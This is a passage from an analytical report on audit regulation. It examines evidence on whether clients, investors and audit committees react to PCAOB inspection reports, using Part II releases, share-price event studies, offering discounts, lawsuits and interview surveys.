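Muriel counted only dismissals after the sanction, so the count is not evidence that clients ignored Part II. The clients most worried about Deloitte's quality control had also already had nearly four years to leave.

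### When all of the Big Four had one

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) should offer a cleaner case, because the PCAOB did not sanction the firm until August 2017. In March 2013 the PCAOB released Part II of its 2008 and 2009 inspection reports on PwC. According to a Reuters story relayed by Going Concern (2013), an accounting news site, an internal PwC memo warned staff that the PCAOB would fault the firm for not promptly fixing problems from audits of 2007 and 2008. PwC's clients were thus reading about work done roughly five years earlier.

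The trouble is that PwC did not stand out for long.

| Firm | First Part II release | PCAOB sanctions up to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | October 2011 | December 2007, October 2013 |
| PwC | March 2013 | August 2017 |
| Ernst & Young | May 2013 | February 2012 |
| KPMG | October 2014 | None |

(The dates for Ernst & Young and KPMG come from the notes to *Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms*. The notes date PwC's releases to May 2009 and August 2010, but these look like the dates of the original reports.)

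By October 2014, all of the Big Four had a public record of uncorrected quality control faults. Clients could still learn something about their own auditor from a release, but releases gave them less and less reason to prefer another Big Four firm. Researchers have a similar problem because they need a large firm without a release for comparison.

Johnson and colleagues used a different starting point in their study of annually inspected firms from 2007 to 2015. They looked for changes 12 months after Part I, when the PCAOB could first have released Part II. Audit fees eventually fell after that date, which they interpret as lost reputation, while abnormal accruals and restatements suggested that the clients' accounts had improved. The actual releases came one to four years later than expected, and fees rose three years after them.

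This fits the idea that clients do not wait for Part II, but the timing is weak evidence about the cause. An annually inspected firm gets a new report roughly every year, so the remediation deadline for one report falls close to the publication of the next. Clients who negotiated lower fees may have been reacting to deficiencies in the new Part I.

The strongest sign of a client reaction at a large firm came after the later releases about KPMG. On 25 January 2019 the PCAOB published quality control criticisms from two KPMG reports originally dated October 2015 and November 2016 (PCAOB, 2019). Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues found that KPMG was then more likely to lose clients to other firms, and that clients who stayed faced higher audit costs, probably because KPMG was spending money to fix the problems. Its audit quality had not differed significantly from its rivals' in the years the criticisms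 covered.

The 2017 scandal over leaked inspection plans also gave clients a reason to leave KPMG. Some of the departures after January 2019 could be a delayed response to it, since large companies take a while to change auditors.

### Publishing Part II at once

Immediate publication would probably inform some clients, mostly companies looking for a new auditor and clients of smaller audit firms. Existing clients would gain less if they already know about the criticisms, as Buslepp and colleagues believe.

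Even Big Four clients could use some of the detail if it came sooner. In its February 2025 release, the PCAOB disclosed that Deloitte's own checks for 2020 had found unreported financial relationships among 20 percent of the partners and principals and 33 percent of the managing directors and managers it sampled. An audit committee that had known this in 2022 could have asked whether anyone on its own audit team was among them, but the question was much less useful four years after the fact.

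If the PCAOB published its criticisms immediately, firms would lose a reward for making repairs. Suppose repairs cost a firm $2 million, and public criticism would cost it $3 million in lost business. Under the present rule, the firm saves $1 million by making the repairs. With immediate publication, it would lose the $3 million whether or not it made them, and repairs would make commercial sense only if they won back at least $2 million of that business. Firms would also have more reason to fight each criticism before publication, as they already do with Part I. The PCAOB called the repair process "central" to its oversight when it released the KPMG criticisms, according to NASBA's *PCAOB Makes KPMG Criticisms Public*.

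However, secrecy can motivate firms only if they expect exposure to hurt them. If clients do not react to Part II releases, the $3 million in the example is close to zero, and publishing immediately would sacrifice little. Firms may still fear embarrassment, lawsuits or a tougher regulator, but those are harder to measure.

Deloitte's record suggests that the threat of publication is not always enough. The PCAOB found the same problem with unreported holdings in four consecutive inspections, from 2018 to 2021. The share of partners and principals who had failed to report holdings was 26 percent, then 34, 25 and 20 percent. The PCAOB was not satisfied with this limited improvement.

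Dee and colleagues worried about the fairness of a bill in Congress that would have let the PCAOB reveal disciplinary proceedings before they ended, because a firm might turn out to be innocent. That objection applies less well to early disclosure of Part II criticisms, which are already final when the Board issues the report and which the firm has had its chance to answer.

This evidence modestly supports ending the 12-month grace period, which would require Congress to change the law. It more strongly supports having the PCAOB release Part II soon after a firm misses its deadline. Clients would then get the criticisms one or two years earlier, and firms would keep their full incentive to fix the problems in time.

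The PCAOB could also find out how much clients learn privately, because it knows which firms received criticisms and fixed them, so that Part II was never published. If those firms lost more clients than similar firms without criticisms, clients must be reacting either to private news about the inspection or to the faults themselves. If they did not, the secrecy is probably denying clients information they would use.

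## How investors respond to inspection reports

Share price reactions are a clearer test of whether the published reports inform people than auditor dismissals are, because a company can learn about an inspection from its auditor, while most shareholders cannot. If a company's shares move when the PCAOB posts a report, someone has probably read it. Researchers have found such movements at small companies when readers can link the company to a particular finding. The evidence for larger companies is much weaker, and one study that found a reaction measured it from the wrong dates.

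### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved a share price, after allowing for movements in the wider market. *Investor Reaction to Financial Disclosures Across Topics* (2018) uses the method on filings in which US companies disclose important events. It estimates the return a share would have earned without the filing and subtracts that from the actual return to get the abnormal return.

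The researcher first fixes day 0, when the news became public, and chooses a window around it, often from the day before to the day after. The extra days catch leaks and slow readers. The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using an earlier period that the news could not have affected:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here b measures how strongly the share follows the market, and a is the share's average return on days when the market is flat. Suppose that a is zero and b is 1.2 for a small company, and that on day 0 the PCAOB publishes a report identifying deficiencies in the work of the company's auditor.

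| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| 0 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −2.4% | −1.8% |
| +1 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.3% | −0.9% |
| Total | +1.0% | +1.2% | −1.6% | −2.8% |

The share fell by 1.6 percent when it should have gained 1.2 percent in that market, so the abnormal return is −2.8 percent. One such result proves little, because small companies' shares often move by several percent for no visible reason. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns of many companies and check whether the average is too large to be chance.

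### The date printed on the report

In an event study, day 0 must be the first day investors could read the report, which is usually later than the date printed on it. The PCAOB normally waits 30 days between the two dates to allow for a possible SEC review, and the gap can be longer. It announced its latest reports on Deloitte and KPMG on 13 August 2026, 12 weeks after the date printed on them. A three-day window around the printed date would miss any reaction to their publication.

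In an undergraduate thesis, *PCAOB Inspections and Market Repercussions*, Wade (2014) matched 4,806 companies with the 2013 reports on their auditors and measured abnormal returns around the reports' printed dates. The returns were positive and significant in all four windows tested, including the printed date alone, and Wade concluded that investors responded favourably to the reports. But if the PCAOB posted the reports weeks after their printed dates, as the 30-day rule makes likely, investors could not yet have read them.

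A likelier explanation is that all the clients of an audit firm share one event date. The 3,890 companies in the sample with Big Four auditors therefore had at most four separate dates among them. If small companies happened to outperform large ones on one of those days, the test would count that coincidence hundreds of times. The benchmark makes this worse, because it was an index that gave the largest companies the most weight.

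Publishing many reports on the same day causes a different problem, because an event study can detect differences between companies but misses most of a reaction that nearly all of them share. Suppose the reports of 13 August raised the share price of every Big Four client by 0.5 percent and left all others unchanged. Because those clients make up about 80 percent of the market's value, the whole market would rise by 0.4 percent. For shares that normally move one for one with the market, an event study would then find an abnormal gain of 0.1 percent at Big Four clients and an abnormal loss of 0.4 percent at all other companies.

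### Companies that readers can identify

The best evidence that investors use the reports comes from *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a working paper on the PCAOB's website. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and 12 colleagues collected the reports' publication dates by hand and compared companies by how easily a reader could connect each one with the findings.

Some auditors have so few clients that readers can link a company to a particular inspection result. Shares of these companies had positive abnormal returns after clean reports and negative ones after reports that found deficiencies. Share prices did not respond when readers could not make that link. The difference in returns between clean and deficient reports was larger when the information was more timely.

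This pattern is hard to explain unless somebody read the reports. A good or bad week for small companies in general would have moved both groups in the same direction. Leaks would have weakened the reaction, since prices would have adjusted before publication.

One would also expect the two-sided reaction if investors knew a report was coming but did not know its result. Suppose 40 percent of the reports on such companies' auditors are deficient, and a deficient report lowers the client's shares by 3 percent. A clean report should then raise them by 2 percent, because the expected gain (60 percent of 2) has to balance the expected loss (40 percent of 3). Otherwise investors could profit by trading just before every report. Among Lennox and Pittman's one-client audit firms, no more than 48 percent of the reports can have listed a deficiency, and the true share was probably not far below that,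 so a clean report gave investors in those firms' clients new information.

Other news released at the same time could account for some of the effect. If an inspection leads a company to restate its accounts, and the company announces this around the report's publication date, its shares may fall even if nobody reads the report. Most such restatements should come earlier, soon after the inspectors raise the problem. Leaving out every company with another announcement in the window would show how much of the effect comes from other news.

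The result on timeliness also has more than one explanation. Old findings are less useful, but late reports may also differ in content. A report probably takes longer when the audit firm disputes the findings, and investors may give disputed findings less weight.

The PCAOB's website has two undated summaries of this research. *Market-Based Incentives for Optimal Audit Quality*, by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, appears to be the earlier version and describes the responses of less identifiable companies as "muted". The other version reports "no price response" and adds the hand-collected dates and robustness tests. The change of wording may overstate the contrast, because a finding of no response usually means that the estimate was not statistically significant, and there could still be a small response.

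Acito and colleagues infer that greater transparency would strengthen the market's incentives for good audits. This is plausible for small companies, but the paper's comparison cannot establish it for large ones. Companies whose auditors have hundreds of clients are mostly bigger and are followed by more analysts, so investors might learn little from a finding about one audit even if the PCAOB named the company.

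The PCAOB also has an interest in research showing that its reports matter. Its research fellows and staff economists write these working papers, and the Board approves the topics in advance, though it does not assess the conclusions. Outsiders could repeat the study, because inspection reports and most of the share prices are public.

### An earlier and broader reaction

An older event study by Offermanns and Peek suggests that prices react more widely. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reports that they studied the share prices of audit firms' clients, using 224 reports from the first round of inspections and 134 from the second, all issued between 2005 and 2010. The market's response to a report was about 29 percent as large as its response to an earnings announcement. Wade reports that Offermanns and Peek measured reactions from the day before a report to the day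 after, and attributed the generally positive reactions to audit firms having done better than investors expected.

A response of 29 percent is surprisingly large, because an earnings announcement is about the company itself, while a shareholder learns from most inspection reports only that the auditor did poor work for some unnamed client. The meaning of the result depends heavily on how the researchers averaged the responses. If they weighted each report equally, tiny audit firms would dominate the average, and the result could be an early sign of the identifiability effect. Weighting each company equally would instead make clients of the largest firms dominate, and the result would then conflict with what Acito and colleagues found.

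The positive average reaction is also odd. Investors may have been too pessimistic about the first reports, when nobody knew what to expect, but they should have learned by the second round. Löhlein reviewed 47 studies and concluded that outsiders do not seem to find either peer reviews or PCAOB reports very useful for decisions, though he also notes that most of the market studies of PCAOB reports found some reaction.

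### The price of new shares

Investors who buy newly issued shares have a stronger reason to look into the auditor. In a seasoned equity offering, a listed company sells new shares, usually below the previous day's closing price. Buyers want this discount because managers know more than buyers do about the company and like to sell when the shares are overpriced. A buyer who doubts the audit has a reason to ask for a bigger discount.

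In *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting*, Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues examined 864 US offerings made between 2006 and 2019 by 490 companies whose auditors were inspected every three years. The average discount to the market price was 11.4 percent if the auditor's latest inspection report was deficient and 8.6 percent if it was clean. After they controlled for the company's size, volatility, accruals and restatements, and for the terms of the offering, the gap was 1.7 percentage points. On shares with a market value of $20 million, that gap would cost the company $340,000.

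The table shows how the gap varied. The intervals come from the published estimates and their t-statistics.

| Companies with triennially inspected auditors | Offerings | Extra discount if the auditor was deficient (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 864 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 3.0 |
| No analyst or one | 479 | 2.2 | −0.2 to 4.6 |
| Two or more analysts | 385 | 0.9 | −0.8 to 2.6 |
| Disclosed a material weakness in controls | 129 | 7.6 | 2.0 to 13.2 |
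| No material weakness | 735 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 2.7 |
| Going concern warning | 201 | −2.1 | −8.1 to 3.9 |
| No going concern warning | 663 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.4 |

The differences mostly make sense. Buyers need the auditor more when no analyst has studied the company or when the company's controls are weak. A going concern warning may have the opposite effect because it already gives buyers the worst news. But many of the differences are imprecisely estimated. Abbott and colleagues made 12 comparisons, using two measures of deficiency and repeating each test on offerings within two years of a report. Only five of the differences are significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. The difference by number of analysts is clear only when the report was recent.

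The effect remained when the researchers left out the 87 offerings whose auditor had a GAAP finding, meaning an allegation that a client's accounts were wrong. Buyers of new shares therefore seem to care about GAAS findings too.

Abbott and colleagues found no significant relationship between deficiency rates and the discount in 2,776 offerings with annually inspected auditors. They used the deficiency rate because none of these auditors ever had a clean report. A rise in the rate from zero to 100 percent was associated with an extra discount of 1.1 points at annually inspected firms and 2.6 points at triennially inspected ones. The difference of 1.5 points has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so the data do not show that buyers treat the two groups differently. Half of the offerings with annually inspected auditors had an auditor with a deficiency rate between 23 and 42 percent, and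 moving from the bottom to the top of that range would change the discount by only about 0.2 points.

The researchers acknowledge that companies that hire deficient auditors may also differ in ways they could not measure. But a high deficiency rate in the auditor's previous report went with a smaller discount. If deficiencies only marked out permanently bad auditors, older findings should have raised the discount too. Abbott and colleagues suggest that buyers compare the two reports and look for improvement. Buyers may not read that carefully when a company has one analyst or none, though the investment banks that price the offerings may. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers had predicted the opposite.

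Clients of deficient auditors were less likely to sell new shares. If the companies facing the worst terms chose not to sell, the 1.7-point gap understates the cost of a deficient auditor. The main result remained when the researchers adjusted for this selection.

### Lawsuits against auditors

Some investors may turn to the reports only after they have lost money. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* describes research by Brant Christensen, Nathan Lundstrom and Nathan Newton, who found that auditors faced more lawsuits after reports that identified deficiencies. When a bankruptcy or similar event gives shareholders a reason to sue, a public record that the auditor violated auditing standards makes their case look stronger. Lundstrom said the researchers find that people "don't really listen" to the PCAOB's warning that its reports are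 not ratings.

The link appeared at smaller audit firms but not clearly at the Big Four. Lundstrom's explanation is that lawyers can learn about a large firm from many sources, while the inspection report may be the only public information about a small one. This matches the results for share prices and new offerings.

The study suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers read the reports, but worse auditors probably make more mistakes, which would attract more lawsuits even if the findings were secret. To test whether lawyers rely on the reports, researchers could check if complaints cite them and if lawsuits start to rise when the PCAOB publishes the findings rather than when the inspectors visit.

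### Fair values after criticism

Investors can become more confident in a company's accounts after inspectors find deficiencies in its auditor's work. Dee, Gunny and Strawser, in *Do Investors Perceive Improvements in Fair Value Accounting for Investment Assets*, studied inspection findings about fair value, the price an asset would fetch if the company sold it today. Accounting rules sort these assets into levels by how the company values them. Level 2 values use market data, such as the prices of similar assets, while level 3 values depend heavily on the company's own assumptions.

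Dee and colleagues used share prices to infer how risky investors considered each class of asset. The more an auditor's inspection report focused on fair-value deficiencies, the more highly investors seemed to rate the reporting of level 2 assets. This link was stronger where the local audit office had more fair-value expertise, but there was no such link for level 3 assets. After the reports, companies' notes on fair value also became easier to read and less hedged as their level 2 holdings grew.

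These results are compatible with a fall in share prices on the day of a bad report, since investors learn that day that a past audit was weak and only later see the effects of the corrections. The difference between the classes is also plausible, because an auditor can check a market price more easily than a company's estimate. But investors could have responded to the better notes without knowing that an inspection had prompted them, so the results are only weak evidence that investors read the reports.

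### Trust in inspected auditors

Inspections can affect share prices even if no investor reads a report. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly prices respond to earnings news. They calculated the earnings surprise, which is the difference between a company's earnings per share and the median analyst forecast, then related it to the abnormal return over the three days around the announcement. If investors trust the accounts more, a surprise of the same size should move the price more.

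After inspections began, share prices responded almost 20 percent more strongly to earnings surprises. A surprise that had previously moved a share's price by 2 percent would now move it by almost 2.4 percent. The increase was concentrated in profitable companies, as Gipper and colleagues expected, since losses are often temporary and investors react less to them.

The researchers used the gradual start of inspections to separate their effect from other changes after the accounting scandals. The PCAOB gave the Big Four limited inspections in 2003, started full inspections of large firms in 2004, and took three years to inspect all the small ones. The researchers compared clients of the large firms with foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. For small firms, they compared clients of auditors first inspected earlier with clients of those first inspected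 later. Investors' response to earnings rose in both tests.

Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably did not cause the increase, which was even stronger at companies exempt from the Act's rule on audits of internal control. The increase was also not concentrated among former Arthur Andersen clients, which had the most trust to regain.

This is good evidence that inspection made accounts more credible, but it does not show that anybody used the reports. The test depends on when the PCAOB inspected an auditor, not on what the inspectors found, so an auditor's clients count as inspected whether or not the inspectors found deficiencies. Investors could have reacted the same way if they knew only that a regulator now checked auditors, or if they noticed that the accounts had improved.

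The reports may explain part of the increase, because at large firms it became statistically significant only after the PCAOB released its reports on the 2003 inspections. But better audits could also explain this timing, since they take time to show up in published earnings, and the effect grew again after the full inspections of 2004. To isolate investors' use of the reports, Gipper and colleagues would have had to compare clients of auditors with good findings to clients of auditors with bad ones.

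Abbott and colleagues report that Lamoreaux, Mauler and Newton studied foreign companies registered with the SEC. Companies from countries that allowed PCAOB inspections had a lower estimated cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, than companies from countries that did not. There was little evidence that the cost varied with the inspectors' findings.

*Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections* (2011) found that investors reacted to the lack of inspection itself. In August 2009 the PCAOB named the foreign auditors it had not inspected, and their clients' shares fell. The list contained no inspection findings, only one simple fact about each auditor that investors could easily match to a company.

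### Small companies and noisy prices

The result for identifiable companies depends on shares whose volatile prices make investors' reactions hard to detect. In the offerings that Abbott and colleagues examined, daily volatility averaged 4.9 percent at clients of triennially inspected auditors, against 2.9 percent at clients of annually inspected ones. At the higher rate, the typical swing over three days is about 8.5 percent. With 100 companies after clean reports and 100 after deficient ones, the two groups' average three-day returns would have to differ by about 2.4 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

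That is a large effect to expect from an inspection report. Wade cites a study in which KPMG's clients lost 3 percent in 2002, after the firm became caught up in a fraud at the German company ComROAD. If the true gap after inspection reports were one point, a sample of that size would usually miss it, and any statistically significant estimate in the right direction would be more than double the true gap. With 1,000 companies in each group, a gap of about 0.75 points would be large enough to detect.

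Thin trading adds to the noise. If nobody trades a share on the day of publication, its last recorded price is out of date, and the reaction may fall outside the window. Prices can also jump without any news. If buyers offer 95 cents for a share and sellers ask $1.05, a sale at the lower price followed by one at the higher price looks like a gain of more than 10 percent. But there is no obvious reason for these problems to produce gains after clean reports and losses after deficient ones, so they are more likely to hide a real reaction than to create a false one.

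Missing prices could distort the result more. *Insider Purchases Far Below the 52-Week High* (2026) studied very small companies whose managers and directors had bought shares between 2018 and 2024. The study lost about 35 percent of the purchases because its price source did not cover them. The loss was 48 percent for 2018 and 14 percent for 2024, probably because many of the companies from the earlier years have since disappeared. If companies with bad audits fail more often, a similar gap in an inspection study would remove some of the cases that matter most. Of the remaining purchases, 27 percent were followed by an abnormal gain of more than 10 percent within 30 days, although the median gain was 1.3 percent.

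Researchers must also choose the event date, the window, the benchmark, how few clients make a company identifiable, and which reports count as deficient. Two possible dates, four windows, two benchmarks and three options for each of the other two choices give 144 versions of the test. Even if the reports had no effect, about seven versions would be significant at the 5 percent level on average. The robustness tests by Acito and colleagues reduce this worry but do not remove it, because a chance result can pass many tests that use the same companies and dates. A stronger check would fix all the choices in advance and apply them to reports published after the study's sample ended.

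Even if the result is right, it applies to very little of the market. Annually inspected firms audit companies that make up almost 99 percent of US market value, according to a study that Wade cites. Abbott and colleagues put the value of triennially inspected firms' clients at more than $150 billion. If all of those companies were identifiable, a 2 percent price change would change their combined value by about $3 billion, but most are not, since the average auditor in Abbott and colleagues' sample of offerings had 35 clients. For companies with large auditors, there is no convincing evidence that the findings move share prices. The reports probably matter more to shareholders of the smallest companies, who often have no analyst research to rely on.

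## What audit committees and investors say they do with the reports

Asking people whether they read the reports is more direct than inferring it from dismissals and share prices. About two-thirds of the audit committee chairs whom PCAOB staff interviewed in 2025 said they had looked at their auditor's latest report or at other material on the PCAOB's website, but many rely mainly on the auditor's own summary. Nearly all the chairs oversee audits by large firms, so their answers provide little evidence about the small companies where the reports seem to matter most. Investors seem to read the reports less than the chairs do.

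### Complaints at the April 2026 meeting

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, a panel of 15 investors, investor advocates and other experts, met on 29 April 2026. Members said that audit committees do not always receive inspection reports, or necessarily find them useful when they do, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*. Ken Goldman, a former finance chief of Yahoo who sits on several boards, said he has to request the reports. They are free to download, so he presumably meant that auditors do not provide them unless asked. He proposed that the PCAOB require firms to give audit committees the reports every year, and Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, liked the idea.

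Diana Glassman, of the investment manager Federated Hermes, called the reports "very noisy" and wanted only the main points. In another session that day, recorded in the PCAOB's unofficial transcript *Investor Advisory Group Meeting* (2026), she described what she reads about a company. She starts with the critical audit matters, where the auditor describes the hardest judgements in that year's audit, then turns to management's discussion of the results and to the risk factors. Unlike these three sources, inspection reports seldom identify the company.

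Jason Nagler, who represents an organisation whose members hold $45 trillion in assets, said that his members are "not reading these reports" and think audit quality is fine. He wanted the PCAOB to concentrate on restatements, trends in quality and the largest companies. He saw little point in telling investors about minor independence breaches that a firm's own controls had caught, a description that would cover all 105 instances in Ernst & Young's latest report.

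Nagler also said that a small company with a small auditor poses much less risk to the capital markets. Share prices at such companies seem to respond to the reports, but a fund that holds most of the stocks in the market has no reason to sell one of them because of a weak audit at an unnamed company.

Jeffrey Mahoney, of the Council of Institutional Investors, saw more value in the reports. He said they can help big investors decide how to vote on appointing the auditor and electing audit committee members. This is a possible use, but we would need examples of votes that a report changed to show that investors actually use the reports this way.

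The harshest remark came from an audit firm, and the chairman, Logothetis, repeated it. He said he had asked representatives of the six largest audit firms how audit committees worked with the PCAOB, and one replied that the committees "have tuned out the PCAOB". The firm was describing its clients, and audit firms have an interest in the regulator believing that nobody wants its findings. In the session that the PCAOB transcribed, Logothetis used the same remark as a warning, saying that committees would eventually tune the PCAOB out unless it met them more often.

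Goldman's experience suggests how audit committees might come to ignore the PCAOB. He said auditors used to complain to him about it constantly, and that he formed a better impression only after joining its advisory groups. Most of his friends on audit committees have never met with the PCAOB, so their impressions of it come largely from the firms it inspects.

These are the views of a few well-informed people, so they cannot show how common the problems are. People who volunteer to advise an audit regulator probably know more about inspections than most investors. If they struggle with the reports, others are unlikely to find the reports easier. Sandy Peters, another speaker, said one would have to start by explaining to some investors who the PCAOB is.

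### What audit committee chairs told the PCAOB

PCAOB staff interview audit committee chairs each year. The table combines figures from the PCAOB's *2024 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2025) and *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026).

| | 2024 interviews | 2025 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs interviewed | 272 | More than 250 |
| Auditor belongs to one of the six global networks | 78% | 82% |
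| Another annually inspected auditor | 19% | 17% |
| Triennially inspected US auditor outside the networks | 2% | Under 1% |
| Auditor of a broker-dealer | 1% | Under 1% |
| Chair reviews the auditor's report or other information on the PCAOB's website | "Most" | 65% |

The 65 percent figure probably overstates how many chairs read the reports, so it may conflict less with the complaints in April than it seems to. A chair who had looked only at a chart on the PCAOB's website could truthfully say yes. The PCAOB's own staff also asked the question, and few directors like to tell a regulator that they ignore its work. If a quarter of those who said yes had only glanced at the website or were being polite, just under half of the chairs would have opened a report.

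The choice of chairs probably pushes the figure up too. In 2024 the staff interviewed chairs of companies whose audits they were inspecting, and those chairs had an unusually good reason to look up the results. The sampling error, about six percentage points either way for 250 people, is a smaller problem than any of these.

The interviews also included very few audit committee chairs at clients of triennially inspected auditors, the companies for which other evidence suggests the reports matter. These chairs made up 2 percent of the 272, or about five, and in 2025 there were probably no more than two. That is too few for the 65 percent figure to describe such companies.

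The chairs said inspection results regularly came up when committees assessed their auditors, but were not necessarily decisive. Some treated the results as a red flag or as a way to learn. The most common way to judge an auditor was to talk to the company's managers and other committee members. That is sensible because those people see the auditor at work, but they mostly notice whether the team is responsive and knows the industry, and do not see whether it tested enough transactions.

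Many chairs also said they compare Part I.A deficiency rates over time and between firms. The PCAOB cautions against these comparisons. The latest rates are too imprecise to rank the Big Four, but they would help a committee choose between a Big Four firm and one of the next two networks.

In the 2024 interviews, audit committee chairs said the findings were particularly important when the committee was considering changing firms. This fits the evidence that companies leaving a deficient auditor rarely chose another with a deficient report. But a committee content with its auditor has little use for a ranking, so most committees in any given year would have no occasion to act on the reports, even if every committee looking for a new auditor read them closely.

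Many chairs learned about inspections mainly from the auditor, through slides, summaries or conversation. Goldman and the 65 percent may therefore both be right, since a committee could review the results every year without receiving the report. A good summary can be more useful than the report, because the auditor knows whether the inspectors looked at the company's audit and which findings are relevant to it. But the firm that the inspectors criticised also decides what the summary includes. The chairs said that these presentations varied in depth and openness.

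Some audit committee chairs were frustrated by how late the reports arrive, especially the quality control criticisms in Part II. Their frustration suggests that at least these chairs want the information.

### A letter and a survey from the Center for Audit Quality

The Center for Audit Quality, whose members are audit firms, has an Audit Committee Council made up of audit committee members and chairs. According to Corporate Board Member's *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities*, the Council told the PCAOB in a letter that committees care about the most severe findings and that the present reports do not make these clear enough. It also asked for more timely and consistent inspections and more attention to firms' quality control systems.

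The Council is formally independent, but audit firms also want some of the things it requests, such as less pressure on audit teams and fewer overlapping rules. A letter from a group like this cannot show how many directors open the reports. The complaint about severity is more persuasive because it agrees with Goldman, who said in April that he wanted the reports to distinguish better between real errors and paperwork problems.

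In August 2026, a week after the PCAOB published its reports on the six largest firms, the Center for Audit Quality cited a survey of institutional investors. Eighty percent agreed that performance metrics "without sufficient context" are not enough to judge an audit or the firm that performed it. The Center did not say in the article how many investors it had asked, or when.

The result is almost no evidence of whether investors use inspection reports, because someone who had never seen one could agree with the statement, and so could someone who reads every one. A metric without *sufficient* context is inadequate by definition, so it is a little surprising that a fifth of investors did not agree. The Center adds that investors consider several sources, including audit reports, the firms' own reports on quality, inspection reports and reputation, but it does not rank them. A better survey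 would ask investors which inspection report they last opened and what they did afterwards.

Download records would be better still. The PCAOB could count how often people open each report and check whether the numbers rise before shareholders vote on auditors. The count would miss anyone who relies on an auditor's slides, but it would settle whether investors like Nagler's members are typical.

### What committees can learn in private

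An audit committee can learn far more about an inspection from its auditor than from the published report. The law stops the PCAOB from telling a company what inspectors found in its audit. In their account of the 2024 interviews, PCAOB staff explain that they cannot share results even with the chair of the committee concerned. The audit firm is allowed to share them. Davis Polk's *The PCAOB Urges Audit Committees to Ask Auditors Tough Questions* points out that a committee has to ask its auditor, except at the smallest audit firms, where a reader can guess which company a finding concerns.

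The SEC has better access to inspection findings than company directors do. According to Cooley's *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*, the PCAOB routinely gives the SEC inspection information about particular companies, including auditing deficiencies and possible material misstatements, after discussing it with the audit firm. So the SEC could learn of doubts about a company's accounts without the directors responsible for them knowing, if the auditor doesn't tell them.

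Some auditors did keep quiet. By 2012 the PCAOB had received persistent reports that firms were "stonewalling" audit committees about inspections, as Compliance Week put it. The PCAOB could not force the firms to talk, so in August of that year it published a 26-page guide for committees. In its announcement, the PCAOB (2012) suggested that they ask about four things:

- whether inspectors had selected the company's audit, and what they found
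- relevant findings from the firm's other audits
- how the firm had responded
- what it was doing about any faults in its quality control

James Doty, then the PCAOB's chairman, urged firms to be candid even about the awkward parts of nonpublic findings.

According to Davis Polk, the guide also advised audit committees to be sceptical when a firm attributes a finding to poor documentation or a difference of professional judgement, because the PCAOB has already considered and rejected those explanations before it publishes. The warning is fair, although the PCAOB was itself a party to the disagreements it decided.

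The profession later endorsed much of this. The Center for Audit Quality's *Discussions with Audit Committees About Inspection Findings and Quality Control Matters* (2019) encourages firms to tell a committee promptly when the PCAOB selects its audit for inspection, without waiting for the report. The firm should then pass on any concern that the opinion lacked support, that the company's accounts or controls might be wrong, or that the auditor might not be independent. It should explain which tests inspectors thought were missing, whether it agrees, and what extra work it has done or why it decided none was necessary. A committee that received all this would learn little more about its own audit from the PCAOB's report a year later, which would cover that audit in a paragraph under a label such as "Issuer B".

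The Center is more cautious about Part II. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes inspection material confidential and keeps it out of most civil lawsuits, and a firm that gave a client its copy of Part II might lose that protection. The worry is reasonable, since auditors appear to face more lawsuits after reports with deficiencies. The Center therefore suggests that firms describe the improvements they are making in response to all reviews of their work, including internal inspections, peer reviews and both parts of the PCAOB's report. A committee could then learn about a firm's new training programme, for example, without learning which faults the PCAOB had criticised or how seriously.

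In the PCAOB's 2025 interviews, audit committee chairs said some auditors had also told them about deficiencies in quality control, which led to longer discussions of the causes and fixes. Buslepp and colleagues suspected that clients know about Part II criticisms before publication, and the interviews support this, although they took place long after the period the study covered.

The New York Stock Exchange requires audit committees to obtain a yearly report from their auditor that goes back five years and includes what the firm has done about the issues raised. Kramer, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks the report has to cover inspection findings whether or not the PCAOB has published them. However, the auditor writes the report, so it makes the first judgement about what is material.

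After the sharp fall in deficiencies at the Big Four, Kramer suggested in September 2026 that their clients ask tougher questions. He wants committees to find out:

- whether the draft report contained findings that the final one does not
- what changed, why, and whether the firm had asked the PCAOB or the SEC for the change
- what the comment forms and the firm's replies said about any finding that disappeared
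- what the firm wrote to either agency in challenging a finding, and what the PCAOB answered

He would ask the same about Part II. A firm's lawyers may object to handing over comment forms for the same reason they keep Part II confidential, but the auditor could still answer the first two questions aloud. Unlike most of the 2012 questions, these would help a committee judge the regulator as well as its auditor.

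### Why silence after publication proves less than it seems

Private disclosure makes it harder to interpret a lack of reaction to the published reports. Suppose the auditor tells the committee about a serious finding in August, seven months before the report's date. The committee questions the partner, the firm does more testing, the accounts turn out to be right, and the committee decides in the autumn to keep the auditor. A researcher who counts dismissals in the year after publication would find none here, even though the inspection had changed what the committee knew and did.

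The prospect of publication may be one reason auditors tell clients about inspection findings first, since a client may recognise itself in the public report.

But this argument does not explain every lack of reaction to the reports. It is strongest for companies whose own audits the PCAOB inspected, since an audit firm's other clients could have heard privately only about findings at other companies. A committee choosing among firms it has never hired also cannot rely on private news in place of the reports.

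Lennox and Pittman studied reports from 2005 to 2007, years before the PCAOB tried to stop auditors from refusing to discuss inspections with clients. If many auditors were refusing then, private knowledge is a poor explanation for why their clients seemed not to react to the reports. It is a better explanation today, because auditors' presentations are a main source for many committees. A new study of client losses at large firms could therefore find even less reaction to publication than Lennox and Pittman did, although committees were better informed.

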